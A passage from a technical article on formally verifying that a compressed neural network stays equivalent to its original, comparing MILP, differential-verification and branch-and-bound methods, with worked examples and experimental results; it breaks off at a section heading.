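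The MILP of Kleine Büning and colleagues could check the same condition if an engineer raised its tolerance τ from a value such as 0.001 to 2.2.

With two classes, the linear condition is the same as the softmax condition. With more, it also admits some inputs on which R is less confident. If there are five classes and the top one leads each of the others by ln 9, its probability is 9/13, or about 0.69. A proof remains valid because it covers more inputs than necessary, but a counterexample may fall below the confidence threshold.

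Teuber and colleagues tested this on the particle-jet classifiers from CERN. They trained four networks, pruned each to five degrees, and retrained each pruned network twice, once for a tenth of a pass over the data and once for a full pass, which gave 40 copies. They posed 40 queries for each copy, with δ from 0.5 to 1 − 10⁻⁷ and boxes that extended between 0.1 and 3 standard deviations around the average input.

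Of the 1,600 queries, 1,427 had a genuine counterexample, partly because 17 of the 40 copies were too inaccurate to plausibly be equivalent to the originals. Those copies had a test accuracy below 57%, compared with about 75% for the four original networks. There were only ten queries where every counterexample VeryDiff found was spurious, so the linear approximation caused little trouble.

VeryDiff proved 77 queries with the difference zonotope and 73 without it. The queries it proved only with the difference zonotope had δ between 0.9 and 0.9999. The queries it proved only without the zonotope had δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, a less useful threshold because it leaves very few inputs to check. For one copy at δ = 0.9, VeryDiff needed 300 seconds with the difference zonotope. Without it, VeryDiff had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes.

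The property depends on how R assigns its confidence. If R is rarely confident, the property can hold because few inputs reach the threshold. If R is often confident and wrong, the property requires T to give the same wrong answers. Teuber and colleagues accept this because they treat the reference network as trustworthy.

### When the networks don't line up

Differential verification needs the two networks to have the same number of layers. The widths can differ, because the tool can pad the narrower layer with neurons that always output 0. But padding doesn't make the networks similar. Take the earlier worked pair on inputs from 0 to 2:

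R(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 1)

T(x) = 0.8·ReLU(x)

T needs one extra neuron to match ReLU(x − 1). In the table of cases, this pair belongs in the row where R's neuron is unstable and T's is negative, so the difference is R's approximated output. The zonotopes bound the final difference between −0.1 and 0.25, while its true range is −0.1 to 0.2. This bound is enough to prove equivalence at ε = 0.25 without any split. Subtracting the two separate zonotopes gives exactly the same range because they share the same input, so the difference zonotope does not improve the bound here.

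The order of the neurons matters too. Suppose R has the hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and T has the same two in the opposite order, with its output weights swapped to match. The networks compute the same function, but their first neurons can differ by as much as 1 when x is between −1 and 1. An engineer could remove this difference by reordering T's neurons. Pruning and quantisation usually keep neurons in place, but the neurons of two separately trained networks have no natural pairing.

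Teuber and colleagues measured the effect of weight changes on small networks that classify rice varieties. When the absolute weight differences added up to less than 20, the difference zonotope made proofs more than 100 times faster in the median case. The speedup shrank as the differences grew. It was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, probably because approximation errors accumulate over more layers.

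VeryDiff is also incomplete. It only splits the input box along its axes and never splits a neuron into its two phases, so it is not guaranteed to eventually settle every query.

### Enumerating the linear pieces of both networks

In 2021, Teuber and colleagues developed the tool NNEquiv for networks of different structure. It uses star sets, which have the same form c + G·u as zonotopes but allow any linear constraints on u, not just a range for each entry. With these constraints, NNEquiv can handle a ReLU exactly. When a set contains both negative and positive values of s, NNEquiv splits it into a part with s ≤ 0 and a part with s ≥ 0, and the ReLU is linear on each.

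NNEquiv first sends the input region through R, which divides the region into pieces on which R is linear. It then sends each of these input pieces through T, which may divide it further. On every final piece, both outputs are linear functions of the same variables, so a linear program can find the largest difference between them.

For the worked pair, this gives two pieces that meet at x = 1, which correspond to the two values of the MILP's 0-1 variable. NNEquiv could find the largest violation by comparing all the pieces, but as written it stops at the first piece where the property fails.

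The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. The first version of NNEquiv took 54,390 seconds, or about 15 hours, on nine benchmark problems. Teuber and colleagues replaced some of the exact divisions with approximations to speed it up.

The enumeration is harder when the networks are similar. If a neuron of R switches on at x = 1 and rounding moves the switch to x = 1.0001 in T, the region between these two values becomes a separate piece. Such thin pieces add work and can cause numerical errors in the linear programs. NNEquiv therefore uses exact fractions to check that a piece is empty before discarding it. For networks whose weights have only been rounded, Teuber and colleagues recommend ReluDiff and NeuroDiff instead.

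### Combining difference bounds with a MILP

QEBVerif already combines the two approaches by using a MILP when its difference bounds are too loose, which makes the method complete. According to Teuber and colleagues, however, QEBVerif's analysis is specific to quantised networks and doesn't apply directly to the pruned networks in their tests.

An engineer could also add difference bounds to a MILP. For each pair of matching neurons, two inequalities would keep the difference between their outputs within its proven range. These inequalities hold for every real input, so they tighten the relaxation without changing the maximal violation. With the two identical copies of ReLU(x), they force the outputs to be equal, which lowers the relaxation's maximum from 0.5 to 0 before any split.

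Differential verification also works for copies that use different activation functions. Kern and colleagues use it to certify their encrypted networks, which keep the original weights but replace the ReLUs with polynomials, so the new difference arises at the activations.

### Two inputs to one network

In 2026, two groups used difference bounds to check global robustness, which concerns any two similar inputs to the same network. The formula for a layer still applies, but both inputs pass through the same weights, so only the term W·Δ remains. Δ no longer starts at 0 because the inputs themselves differ.

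Athavale and colleagues had to find a way to describe two inputs that are close together but can lie anywhere in the region. If both used the same variable, they would always be equal. If each had its own, an input between 0 and 1 could differ from the other by up to 1, even if the property only concerns differences of up to 0.1. Their solution combines a shared variable with a small private one for each input:

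x = 0.5 + 0.45u₁ + 0.05u₂ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45u₁ + 0.05u₃.

Both inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, but they differ by at most 0.1. The tool, TwoSafe, also splits these variables instead of the input range. If it cut the range at 0.5 for both inputs, it would miss pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51.

Global robustness also needs a confidence threshold, because two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Athavale and colleagues check a stricter version, which requires any input near a confidently classified one to have the same class. They also propose a weaker version that applies only when the network is confident about both inputs.

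TwoSafe proved the stricter property for an activity-recognition network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs in 1.4 seconds, with inputs that could differ by up to 0.001 and a confidence threshold of 0.6. An earlier method had reached only 15 ReLUs. Size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. A collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs took almost two hours at a threshold of 0.7 and exceeded the two-hour limit at 0.6. The activity-recognition network's training may have made it easier to verify.

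Fukuda and colleagues use branch and bound to tighten the difference bounds. The usual method splits on whether a neuron's sum s is negative or positive. Their tool, SABRE, splits on the sign of the difference d between the neuron's sums in the two runs. If d is positive, the neuron's outputs differ by between 0 and d, and if it is negative, by between d and 0. Each case has exact linear limits, whereas a single pair of lines covering both cases also encloses impossible values. In a small example, splitting one neuron the usual way bounded the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on d narrowed the range to between −0.067 and 0.15.

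The method is still incomplete because, even when the sign of d is known, the outputs may differ by any amount between 0 and d, and only the phases of the two neurons determine that amount.

Fukuda and colleagues compared SABRE with two versions that split individual neurons. The table counts only problems that the difference bounds could not settle without splitting.

| Benchmark | Solved by splitting on differences | Solved by splitting on neurons, better version |
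|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 27 | 8 |
| Traffic signs | 33 | 24 |
| CIFAR photographs | 23 | 31 |

On the CIFAR photographs, the better method depended on how far apart the two inputs could be. With a limit of 1/256 per pixel value, SABRE solved 5 problems and the other versions solved 16 each. With a limit of 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the others solved 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues explain that splitting on differences has more effect when the bounds on those differences are wide. If the same holds for equivalence checking, splitting on differences would help less for a lightly rounded copy, whose neurons stay close to the original's, than for one that pruning and retraining have changed a lot.

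## What a maximal violation tells us that a single counterexample does not

Differential verification proves an upper bound on the difference between two networks, and a satisfiability solver finds an input on which they differ by too much. Finding the maximal violation gives both an input that reaches it and a proof that no input in the region exceeds it.

### Ranking two copies by their counterexamples

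Take the earlier worked pair again, with x between 0 and 2:

R(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 1)

T(x) = 0.8·ReLU(x)

At ε = 0.15, a satisfiability solver may return any x strictly between 0.75 and about 1.17:

| Input returned | Difference | Excess over 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.7501 | 0.15002 | 0.00002 |
| x = 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| x = 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| x = 1.1 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

A solver that maximises the difference always returns x = 1, with an excess of 0.05.

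Now suppose the engineer has a second copy, 0.5·ReLU(x). It differs from R by 0.5 for every x from 1 to 2, so its largest error is worse than T's. A satisfiability solver might return x = 0.301 for this copy, where the difference is only 0.1505, and x = 1 for T, where the difference is 0.2. Ranking the copies by these counterexamples would make the second copy look better. The maximal violations are 0.2 for T and 0.5 for the second copy, so ranking by them correctly puts T first.

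The exact maximum can also make another proof succeed. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the margin (the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit) to extend robustness results from a pruned network to the original. If each logit differs by at most some amount between the two networks, their margins differ by at most twice that amount.

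Suppose a verifier proves that the pruned network's margin is at least 0.5 throughout a region. If the maximal violation in the Chebyshev norm is 0.2, the original network's margin is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so it is robust too. If we know only that the networks are epsilon-equivalent at ε = 0.3, the lower bound is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which doesn't establish that the original is robust.

### What a stopped run still proves

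During the search, a MILP solver keeps track of two numbers. The incumbent is the largest violation it has found so far, and the bound is a proven ceiling on any violation. The maximum always lies between them, so the interval remains valid if the solver runs out of time:

| Where ε lies | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At or above the bound | The networks are epsilon-equivalent |
| Below the incumbent | They are not, and the incumbent's input is a counterexample |
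| Anywhere else | Undecided |

For the worked pair, the first relaxation has a maximum of about 0.46 at x = 2. Running both networks on x = 2 gives a true difference of 0.1. The largest true difference is therefore between 0.1 and about 0.46, so the pair fails at ε = 0.05 and passes at ε = 0.5, but ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.25 are still undecided. After one split, the incumbent and the bound are both 0.2.

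A wide interval can decide whether two networks are equivalent when a narrow one doesn't. At ε = 0.15, an interval from 0.3 to 9 disproves equivalence, while an interval from 0.14 to 0.16 leaves the question open.

The incumbent may already be the maximum when the run stops. According to Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap*, the solver sometimes finds the best solution early and spends the remaining time proving that nothing better exists. A stopped run may also have no incumbent. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues suspected that the MILP method was slow to find counterexamples because the solver took a long time to find any valid assignment. An engineer can supply a valid assignment by running both networks on an input in the region and giving the solver the resulting values.

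Solvers usually report progress as a relative gap, the distance between the bound and the incumbent divided by the incumbent. According to Gurobi's *MIPGap*, Gurobi stops by default when this gap falls below 0.0001. With an incumbent of 0.2, the bound could still be almost 0.20002.

The relative gap doesn't help prove top-1 equivalence. If the networks always agree, the incumbent is 0, and Gurobi defines the gap as infinite until the bound also reaches 0, so the engineer should watch the bound instead. For epsilon-equivalence at a single ε, the engineer can also have the solver stop once the bound falls to ε by setting *BestBdStop*. Gurobi's documentation recommends including a small tolerance in that parameter's value, because rounding errors in the bound could otherwise prevent the stop.

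### Finding the maximum with yes-or-no queries

A satisfiability solver can also find the maximum if the engineer repeats the query with different thresholds. Suppose interval arithmetic or some other method shows that no violation exceeds U. The engineer first checks whether any input has a violation of at least U/2. If one does, the maximum lies between U/2 and U; otherwise it lies between 0 and U/2. Each query halves the interval, so it takes about log₂(U/w) queries to narrow it to width w.

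For the worked pair, interval arithmetic gives U = 0.5. For a width of 0.01, log₂(50) is about 5.6, so six queries are enough:

| Is there a difference of at least … | Answer | The maximum lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | 0 and 0.25 |
| 0.125 | Yes | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | Yes | 0.1875 and 0.25 |
| 0.21875 | No | 0.1875 and 0.21875 |
| 0.203125 | No | 0.1875 and 0.203125 |
| 0.1953125 | Yes | 0.1953125 and 0.203125 |

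Each further decimal place takes three or four more queries.

*A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) describes two shortcuts that reduce the number of queries. The first raises the lower end of the interval to the violation the solver found. If the second query above returns x = 0.9, the lower end becomes 0.18 instead of 0.125.

The second shortcut uses linear programming. A satisfying assignment includes a choice of one side for every "or" in the formula, and fixing these choices makes the problem linear. Suppose the solver returns x = 1.1, where the neuron ReLU(x − 1) is active and the difference is 0.17. A linear program that maximizes the difference over all inputs in the same case, with x from 1 to 2, finds 0.2 at x = 1. A second query, for a difference above 0.2, has no solution, so two queries and one linear program are enough to show that the maximum is exactly 0.2.

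Sebastiani and Tomasi (2014), in *Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear Rational Costs*, built this kind of search into the SMT solver MathSAT. They found that halving the interval isn't always faster than moving from one solution to the next better one. Halving takes fewer queries, but more of them have no solution, and those usually take much longer because the solver has to rule out every case. Halving alone may also run forever without reaching the exact optimum, so their solver takes an ordinary improvement step after every halving query that has no solution. If the search stops early, the best value found so far is still available, as with a MILP.

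Solvers of this type now form their own category. According to *Exploiting Partial-Assignment Enumeration in Optimization Modulo Theories* (2025), the leading tools generally work by moving from each solution to a better one.

The objection that a satisfiability solver may return only a very small violation therefore applies only to a single query. With enough queries, an engineer gets the same information as from the MILP.

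### The score depends on the scale of the outputs

Multiplying the weights and biases in the last layer of both networks by 10 makes every logit and the maximal violation ten times as large, but doesn't change either network's classifications. This holds for epsilon-equivalence and for top-k equivalence.

Researchers choose different thresholds for different networks. In their 2021 tests, Teuber and colleagues used ε = 0.05 for collision-avoidance networks and ε = 15 for a pair of digit classifiers. A violation of 1 would be large for the collision-avoidance networks but small for the classifiers. Maximal violations are easiest to compare between copies of the same reference network, over the same region.

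The top-1 score has a more direct meaning if T's logits go into a softmax. The score is T's highest logit minus T's logit for R's top class, which is then the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities T gives those two classes. At a score of 0.1, T gives its own top class about 1.1 times the probability it gives R's, and at a score of 3, about 20 times. These ratios are only informative if T is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right.

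The top-1 score also ignores how confident R is. Suppose the region contains these two inputs:

| R's outputs | T's outputs | Top-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (1, 1.01) | 0.01 |
| (1.01, 1) | (0, 5) | 5 |

The solver returns the second input, where R is almost undecided. On the first input, R gives class 1 a probability of over 99%, but T still picks class 2. An engineer who trusts R would probably worry more about the first input. Requiring R's top class to lead by a clear margin, as δ-top-1 equivalence does, excludes the second.

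### The worst input and the share of bad inputs

The maximum describes a single input, so it does not measure how common large differences are. The worked pair has a maximal violation of 0.2, and its outputs differ by more than 0.15 on about 21% of the region. A copy that always outputs R(x) − 0.2 has the same maximal violation, but it differs from R by more than 0.15 everywhere.

In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) make this objection to worst-case checks in general. Two compressed networks may both fail the check at a given ε, even though one exceeds ε on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. Li et al. propose a property with two parameters, ε and γ, which holds if the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the region's volume. They also define a certified radius, the largest distance from a given input within which a random input satisfies the ε limit with probability at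 least γ.

To prove such a property, SimCert first bounds the output difference from below and above by linear functions of the input, as other differential verifiers do. It then uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its average. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the quantity's range. Bernstein's also uses its variance, which Li and colleagues expect to be small for the difference between a network and its compressed copy.

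In their illustration, x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the output difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality proves that the difference stays within 0.5 for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6%. Both figures are far below the true share, which is at least about 78%, because the upper line never reaches 0.5 and the lower line falls below −0.5 only when x is below about −0.56. We can calculate this directly with one input, but it is much harder with hundreds, where a general inequality becomes more useful.

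A share of the volume also differs from a share of the inputs that a network will receive. Most points in the space of 8-by-8-pixel images look like random noise. Two digit classifiers that agree on 99% of that space could still disagree on many real digits. To estimate how often they will disagree in use, an engineer needs a sample of realistic inputs.

### Measuring how safely two networks agree

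When epsilon-equivalence holds, the maximal violation still gives the margin by which it holds. If ε = 0.25 and the maximal violation is 0.2, the margin is 0.05.

The top-1 score of Kleine Büning and colleagues can't show this, because it is never below 0. If T always picks the same class as R, the score is 0 everywhere, whether T's smallest lead is 0.01 or 5.

To fix this, we can leave R's class out of the comparison and use

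d = (largest t_j over all classes j other than R's choice) − t_R,

where t_R is again T's output for R's choice. If the networks disagree, T's highest class is one of the others, so the score is the same as before. If they agree, the score is negative, and its size is T's lead for the shared class. A maximum of −1.3 means that R's choice leads by at least 1.3 in T on every input in the region. This is the robustness margin from earlier, with R's choice in place of the correct label. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, use the same quantity with the opposite sign when they define robustness, so positive values mean that the property holds.

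The change needs no additional 0-1 variables. In the earlier encoding, p_j = 1 marks R's class and q_j = 1 marks the class selected in T. Adding the constraint p_j + q_j ≤ 1 for every class makes these two classes differ. We also have to drop the constraint that T's selected output is its highest, but the solver still selects the largest remaining output because the program maximises d.

The top-k score for larger k has a milder form of the same problem. It can be negative, but it is 0 whenever R's choice is exactly in k-th place in T, no matter how far ahead of the next class it is. Here, the solution is to subtract t_R from the k-th largest output among the other classes. The table shows both versions when R picks class 2:

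| T's outputs | Top-1, original | Top-1, corrected | Top-2, original | Top-2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 9, 4) | 0 | −5 | −5 | −7 |
| (2, 4.1, 4) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| (6, 5, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| (6, 1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

### The distance to the nearest disagreement

We can ask how far from typical data two networks first disagree instead of how badly they disagree. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) lists maximum violation and minimum disturbance as common objectives for MILP verification. For a single network, the minimum adversarial distortion is an example of a minimum disturbance. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) uses MILP in a similar way to compute the largest input region in which a power-system classifier's output stays the same.

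The goal is to find the largest radius around a centre c within which two networks agree on every input. Maximising the radius subject to the constraints that x lies within it and that the networks agree on x does not achieve this, because the constraints require agreement on only one input. A MILP solver can satisfy them by setting x = c, where the networks agree, and then increase the radius without limit.

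Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore search for the nearest counterexample:

minimise the radius v, subject to r = R(x), t = T(x), f(r, t) ≥ h and ‖x − c‖ ≤ v.

Here f is the violation score and h is a small positive threshold. If h were 0, the original top-1 score would meet the condition even where the networks agree, and the solver would return the centre with a radius of 0. The condition f(r, t) > 0 can't be used instead, because MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities.

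Because of the threshold, the result rules out violations of at least h at smaller radii but doesn't quite prove equivalence there, since smaller violations remain possible. In the worked pair with ε = 0.15, if the centre is x = 0.5 and the required difference is at least 0.16, the nearest such input is x = 0.8 and the program returns a radius of 0.3. But the difference already exceeds 0.15 just above x = 0.75, just over 0.25 from the centre.

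To close this gap, Kleine Büning and colleagues use the maximising program to check a slightly smaller, fixed radius. At a radius of 0.29, it would find a difference of 0.158 at x = 0.79, so the networks are not equivalent within that radius. At a radius of 0.25, it would find a maximum of exactly 0.15 and prove equivalence. Results for fixed radii can also give the search for the minimum a lower and an upper limit to start from.

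The radius has the advantage of being in the units of the input, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect it if h is scaled to match. It does depend on the norm and the centre. Teuber and colleagues (2024) repeat other researchers' criticism that a small ball around a data point isn't necessarily a meaningful set of inputs. A slightly blurred digit and a digit with a stray dark pixel may be the same distance from the centre.

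### The experiments on handwritten digits

Kleine Büning and colleagues used the radius to compare compressed copies of a digit classifier. The original has 64 inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLUs, and 10 outputs, written 32-16-10. They made one series by pruning the smallest weights in steps of 10%, retraining after each step with the pruned weights fixed at zero. They also trained smaller student networks on the original's outputs, including 30-10, 36-10, 18-18-10 and 12-12-12-10.

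To choose the centres, they split their clusters of training images until each cluster had a single label, then took the five densest. These clusters, labelled a to e, contain 66 to 91 images each. They ran the solver Gurobi on a laptop with a two-core processor and 8 GB of memory. Before each run, they tightened the neuron bounds with interval arithmetic and with small MILPs that each covered two layers and stopped after 20 seconds.

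For the pruned networks, the top-1 equivalence radius changed as follows:

| Weights pruned | Radius within which the copy matches the original |
|---|---|
| Up to 50% | Fluctuates around a steady level for each cluster |
| 60% and 70% | Falls for clusters b and d; stays level or rises for a, c and e |
| 80% and 90% | Collapses |

They suggest that about half the parameters are enough to capture what the original learned about these clusters. With fewer, the copy may concentrate on the digits that are easiest to classify, which would explain why some radii rise at 60% and 70%. At 80% and above, the copy no longer has enough capacity.

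Among the student networks, shape mattered as well as size. The 12-12-12-10 network has 36 ReLUs, as many as the 36-10 and 18-18-10 networks, but its radii were sometimes much smaller. It also had the lowest accuracy of the students. On clusters a to d, most students had radii similar to those of networks with up to 50% of their weights pruned. On cluster e, they matched the larger radius of the 70% pruned network.

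The top-1 runs took between 1 and 30 minutes. Students with fewer ReLUs were usually faster to check than pruned networks because they needed fewer 0-1 variables. Among the pruned networks, sparser ones were faster. Top-2 equivalence was harder, and the solver often reached the three-hour time limit with only lower and upper bounds on the radius. The top-2 radii were generally larger than the top-1 radii, as expected from a weaker property. The 12-12-12-10 network also trailed the other students by less, so its wrong answers near the clusters may often have been close seconds.

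The counterexamples near cluster a are more useful than the unrealistic image that the solver found without a restriction on the inputs. One lies within a Manhattan distance of 13.6 from the centre, which is less than the change from a fully white to a fully black pixel. Kleine Büning and colleagues think it looks like a 0, and the original network classifies it as a 0, but the 20% pruned network classifies it as a 6. Another lies within a distance of 27.2, and the original classifies it as a 5 while the 50% pruned network classifies it as a 0. They think that the original is wrong in this case and suggest retraining it on the image. A person still has to judge which network is right when the two differ.

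This is a small study of one original network. The five densest clusters are probably among the easiest regions, and a second training run might give a different pattern, so the 50% figure may not apply to other networks. The published results are radii, not maximal violations, so they show that a distance can distinguish light from heavy pruning but don't test whether the size of the violation can.

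### Testing whether the score predicts harm

To test whether a larger maximal violation means more harm in use, researchers could make a few dozen compressed copies of one network, all with about the same test accuracy. They would choose the input regions in advance and compute each copy's maximal violation and equivalence radius. They would then run the copies on data collected later from real use and count the harmful mistakes that the original would not have made. If maximal violation predicts harm, copies with larger violations should make more of these mistakes.

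The score would also have to predict more than faster measurements do. For instance, the 12-12-12-10 student had small radii and low accuracy, but an engineer could have rejected it on accuracy alone. A fair comparison would include how often each copy disagrees with the original on a realistic sample, and the largest difference in that sample. Both take only as long as running the networks on that sample.

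For a controller, the test should also include what happens after the error. Suppose one copy of a steering network is wrong by 15 degrees for a single camera frame, and another is always wrong by half a degree. The first has a maximal violation 30 times as large, but the car may barely move off course before the network corrects it on the next frame, while the second copy could let the car drift slowly out of its lane. Researchers could start a driving simulation at each copy's worst input and measure how far the car leaves its path. If the maximal violation didn't predict that distance, engineers could still use it to prove that a copy stays within a tolerance, but they would have no good reason to rank copies by it.

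## Whether maximising costs more than deciding

In the worst case, finding the largest violation is about as hard as deciding whether two networks are equivalent within a tolerance ε. In practice, how much longer maximising takes depends on how close ε is to the largest violation. The 2021 and 2024 tool comparisons provide little evidence about this difference because the tools differ in too many other ways.

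### The worst case

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

Teuber and colleagues proved that finding a violation is NP-complete, for epsilon-equivalence in 2021 and for top-1 equivalence in 2024. Proving equivalence means showing that no violation exists, so it is coNP-complete.

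The 2021 proof used the counterexample itself as evidence of a violation, but didn't limit how many digits its real-valued entries might need. The 2024 paper repairs the proof by instead using a list of the phases of every ReLU in both networks. Once the phases are fixed, all the constraints are linear. For epsilon-equivalence in the Chebyshev norm, two linear programs per output then find the largest difference. For top-1 equivalence, there is one linear program for each ordered pair of classes k and j, which requires R to rank class k first and maximises t_j − t_k. Ten classes give 90 programs, each solvable in polynomial time.

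To show that the problem is also as hard as any other in NP, the 2021 proof starts from the known NP-complete problem of deciding whether a network N has an input that, together with its output, satisfies a given list of linear constraints. The reference network R is N itself. The test network T outputs N(x) + max(0, 2ε − D), where D is at most ε exactly when all the constraints hold. R and T therefore differ by at least ε on exactly those inputs for which the constraints hold.

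For example, let ε = 1 and let the only constraint be that N's output y is at most 3, so D = max(0, y − 2). When y rises from 2.5 to 3.4, D rises from 0.5 to 1.4, but the difference between the outputs falls from 1.5 to 0.6.

The top-1 proof uses a reference network that always picks class 1, while T picks class 2 exactly when the input strictly satisfies every constraint. Top-1 equivalence is therefore hard to check even when the reference network always picks the same class. Finding a violation of δ-top-1 equivalence is at least as hard, but the argument from phases doesn't apply there because a linear program can't express softmax.

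The maximal violation is the optimal value of one of the linear programs in the argument from phases, so the number of digits needed to write it down grows only polynomially with the size of the networks. Repeatedly halving the interval, as in the earlier example with yes-or-no queries, therefore finds the maximum after polynomially many queries, and a fast method for deciding would give a fast method for maximising. But maximising could still take 50 queries where deciding takes one, and we can infer little about ordinary networks from the worst case.

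### Which cases a verdict lets the solver skip

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) treats maximising and deciding as two versions of one search. Bunel and others first described this search in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (revised 2018).

They first add layers to the network until it has a single output whose sign shows whether the property holds. If the property is that an output is at least b, the added layer subtracts b. If several conditions must all hold, a further layer takes the smallest result, and if one condition is enough, it takes the largest. They then minimise this output. Its negative is a violation score, so minimising the output maximises the violation.

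A full maximisation starts without an incumbent, discards every case whose bound is no higher than the incumbent, and ends when the incumbent and the bound meet. To get only a verdict, Bunel and colleagues start with the incumbent set to the threshold, so the solver can discard every case that can't exceed it, and they stop at the first real violation.

Suppose the maximal violation is 0.2, the solver has already found an input that reaches it, and four cases are still open:

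| Bound on the case | Full maximisation | Verdict at ε = 0.25 | Verdict at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Split | Split | Split |
| 0.3 | Split | Split | Discard |
| 0.22 | Split | Discard | Discard |
| 0.15 | Discard | Discard | Discard |

At ε = 0.15, the incumbent is already a counterexample, so the search ends without splitting any of the four.

When the networks are equivalent, a solver that only has to decide whether they are can skip the cases whose bounds lie between the maximal violation and ε. There are few such cases if ε is only just above the maximum. When the networks are not equivalent, the solver can stop at the first counterexample. But if ε is only just below the maximum, there may be very few counterexamples, and finding one can take almost as long as finding the maximum.

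In the earlier worked pair, the first relaxation had a maximum of about 0.46, and one split lowered the bound to the true maximum of 0.2. Deciding equivalence at ε = 0.5 needs no split. Deciding at ε = 0.25 needs the same split as the full maximisation, so it saves no work. At ε = 0.15, the solver can stop after one of the two cases if it starts with the one that contains x = 1.

For top-1 equivalence, the saving depends on which score the program uses. The score of Kleine Büning and colleagues is 0 wherever the networks agree, so for an equivalent pair the maximum and the threshold are both 0. No bound can lie between them, so maximising takes no more work than deciding. The corrected score, which leaves out R's class, can be negative. If its maximum is −1.3, a full maximisation, which measures how safely the networks agree, must also split the cases with bounds between −1.3 and 0. A solver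 that only decides equivalence could discard those cases.

### SMT solvers as branch and bound

The SMT solvers Reluplex and Planet fit the same scheme. Splitting a ReLU into its two phases is equivalent to fixing a 0-1 variable in a MILP solver. If the constraints of a case contradict each other, the case contains no violation above the threshold. Reluplex searches for a counterexample by making repairs, and stops if it finds one. Both solvers also learn from conflicts, unlike the basic branch-and-bound algorithm.

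Reluplex and Planet differ more in how tightly they bound each case. For an undecided ReLU, Reluplex uses only y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y ≤ M. With m = −2 and M = 3, these constraints allow y = 3 at s = 0, while Planet's triangle allows at most 1.2.

A small network from Bunel and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Its output is

y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2),

with both inputs between −2 and 2, and the property is y > −5. The sum s = x1 + x2 lies between −4 and 4. Under Reluplex's constraints, both neurons can output 4 at once, so y could be as low as −8 and the solver has to split. With triangles, the first neuron outputs at most (s + 4)/2 and the second at most (4 − s)/2. These add up to 4, so y is at least −4 and the property holds without any split. The bound is also the exact minimum, which the network reaches at x1 = x2 = 2, so in this case the exact answer costs nothing extra.

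The choice between MILP and SMT is therefore separate from the choice between maximising and deciding.

### The same program with and without an objective

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* tests a MILP method called MIPplanet, which uses the solver Gurobi, the big-M encoding and neuron bounds from Planet's triangle relaxation. MIPplanet minimises the network's output, but a callback interrupts Gurobi as soon as the output is negative, because that already gives a counterexample. The objective therefore guides the search, but the solver never has to find the exact minimum when the property is false.

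The supplement compares this version with three others that have no objective and only look for a valid assignment:

| Version | Objective | Neuron bounds | Big-M constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet-opt (same as MIPplanet) | Minimise, stop at a counterexample | Linear programs | Separate m and M |
| Planet-feasible | None | Linear programs | Separate m and M |
| Planet-symfeasible | None | Linear programs | One symmetric constant |
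| Interval | None | Interval arithmetic | Separate m and M |

The first two versions differ only in the objective, so comparing them is close to a controlled test. On 500 queries about a small network that predicts vehicle collisions, only Planet-opt got every answer right. The others finished in time but stopped at assignments where the output was exactly zero, some of which were not real counterexamples. On deeper aircraft collision-avoidance networks, performance depended on the quality of the bounds. The interval version was much slower than the rest, and the version with a symmetric constant did worse than the two with separate constants.

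Bunel and his co-authors recommend including an objective and mention no loss of speed. However, they tested only single networks and stopped the optimisation early, so they did not measure how much longer it takes to reach the exact optimum.

The main experiments compared MIPplanet, Reluplex and Planet with new branch-and-bound methods, using one processor core and a two-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved 149 of the 188 aircraft queries, the most of any existing method. The best new method, BaBSB, solved 185 within one hour and reached Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. BaBSB splits the input region instead of the neurons, uses quick estimates to choose each split, and recomputes all the neuron bounds for each new subregion.

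On a sample of 20 aircraft queries, MIPplanet spent an average of 0.017 seconds per case and BaBSB spent 1.81 seconds, more than 100 times as long. BaBSB was still faster overall because its tighter bounds left far fewer cases to examine. None of these methods computes an exact optimum for a false property, so better bounds and branching alone can change the speed by a factor of 100.

A third set of queries used networks that decide whether a digit is odd or even. Here the experimenters could set the margin by which a property held or failed, from −10,000 to 10,000. Properties with large margins were easy to settle, whether they held or failed, and those with small margins were significantly harder. This fits the pattern in the table of open cases, where the solver can skip little work when the threshold is close to the maximum.

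### The 2021 comparison

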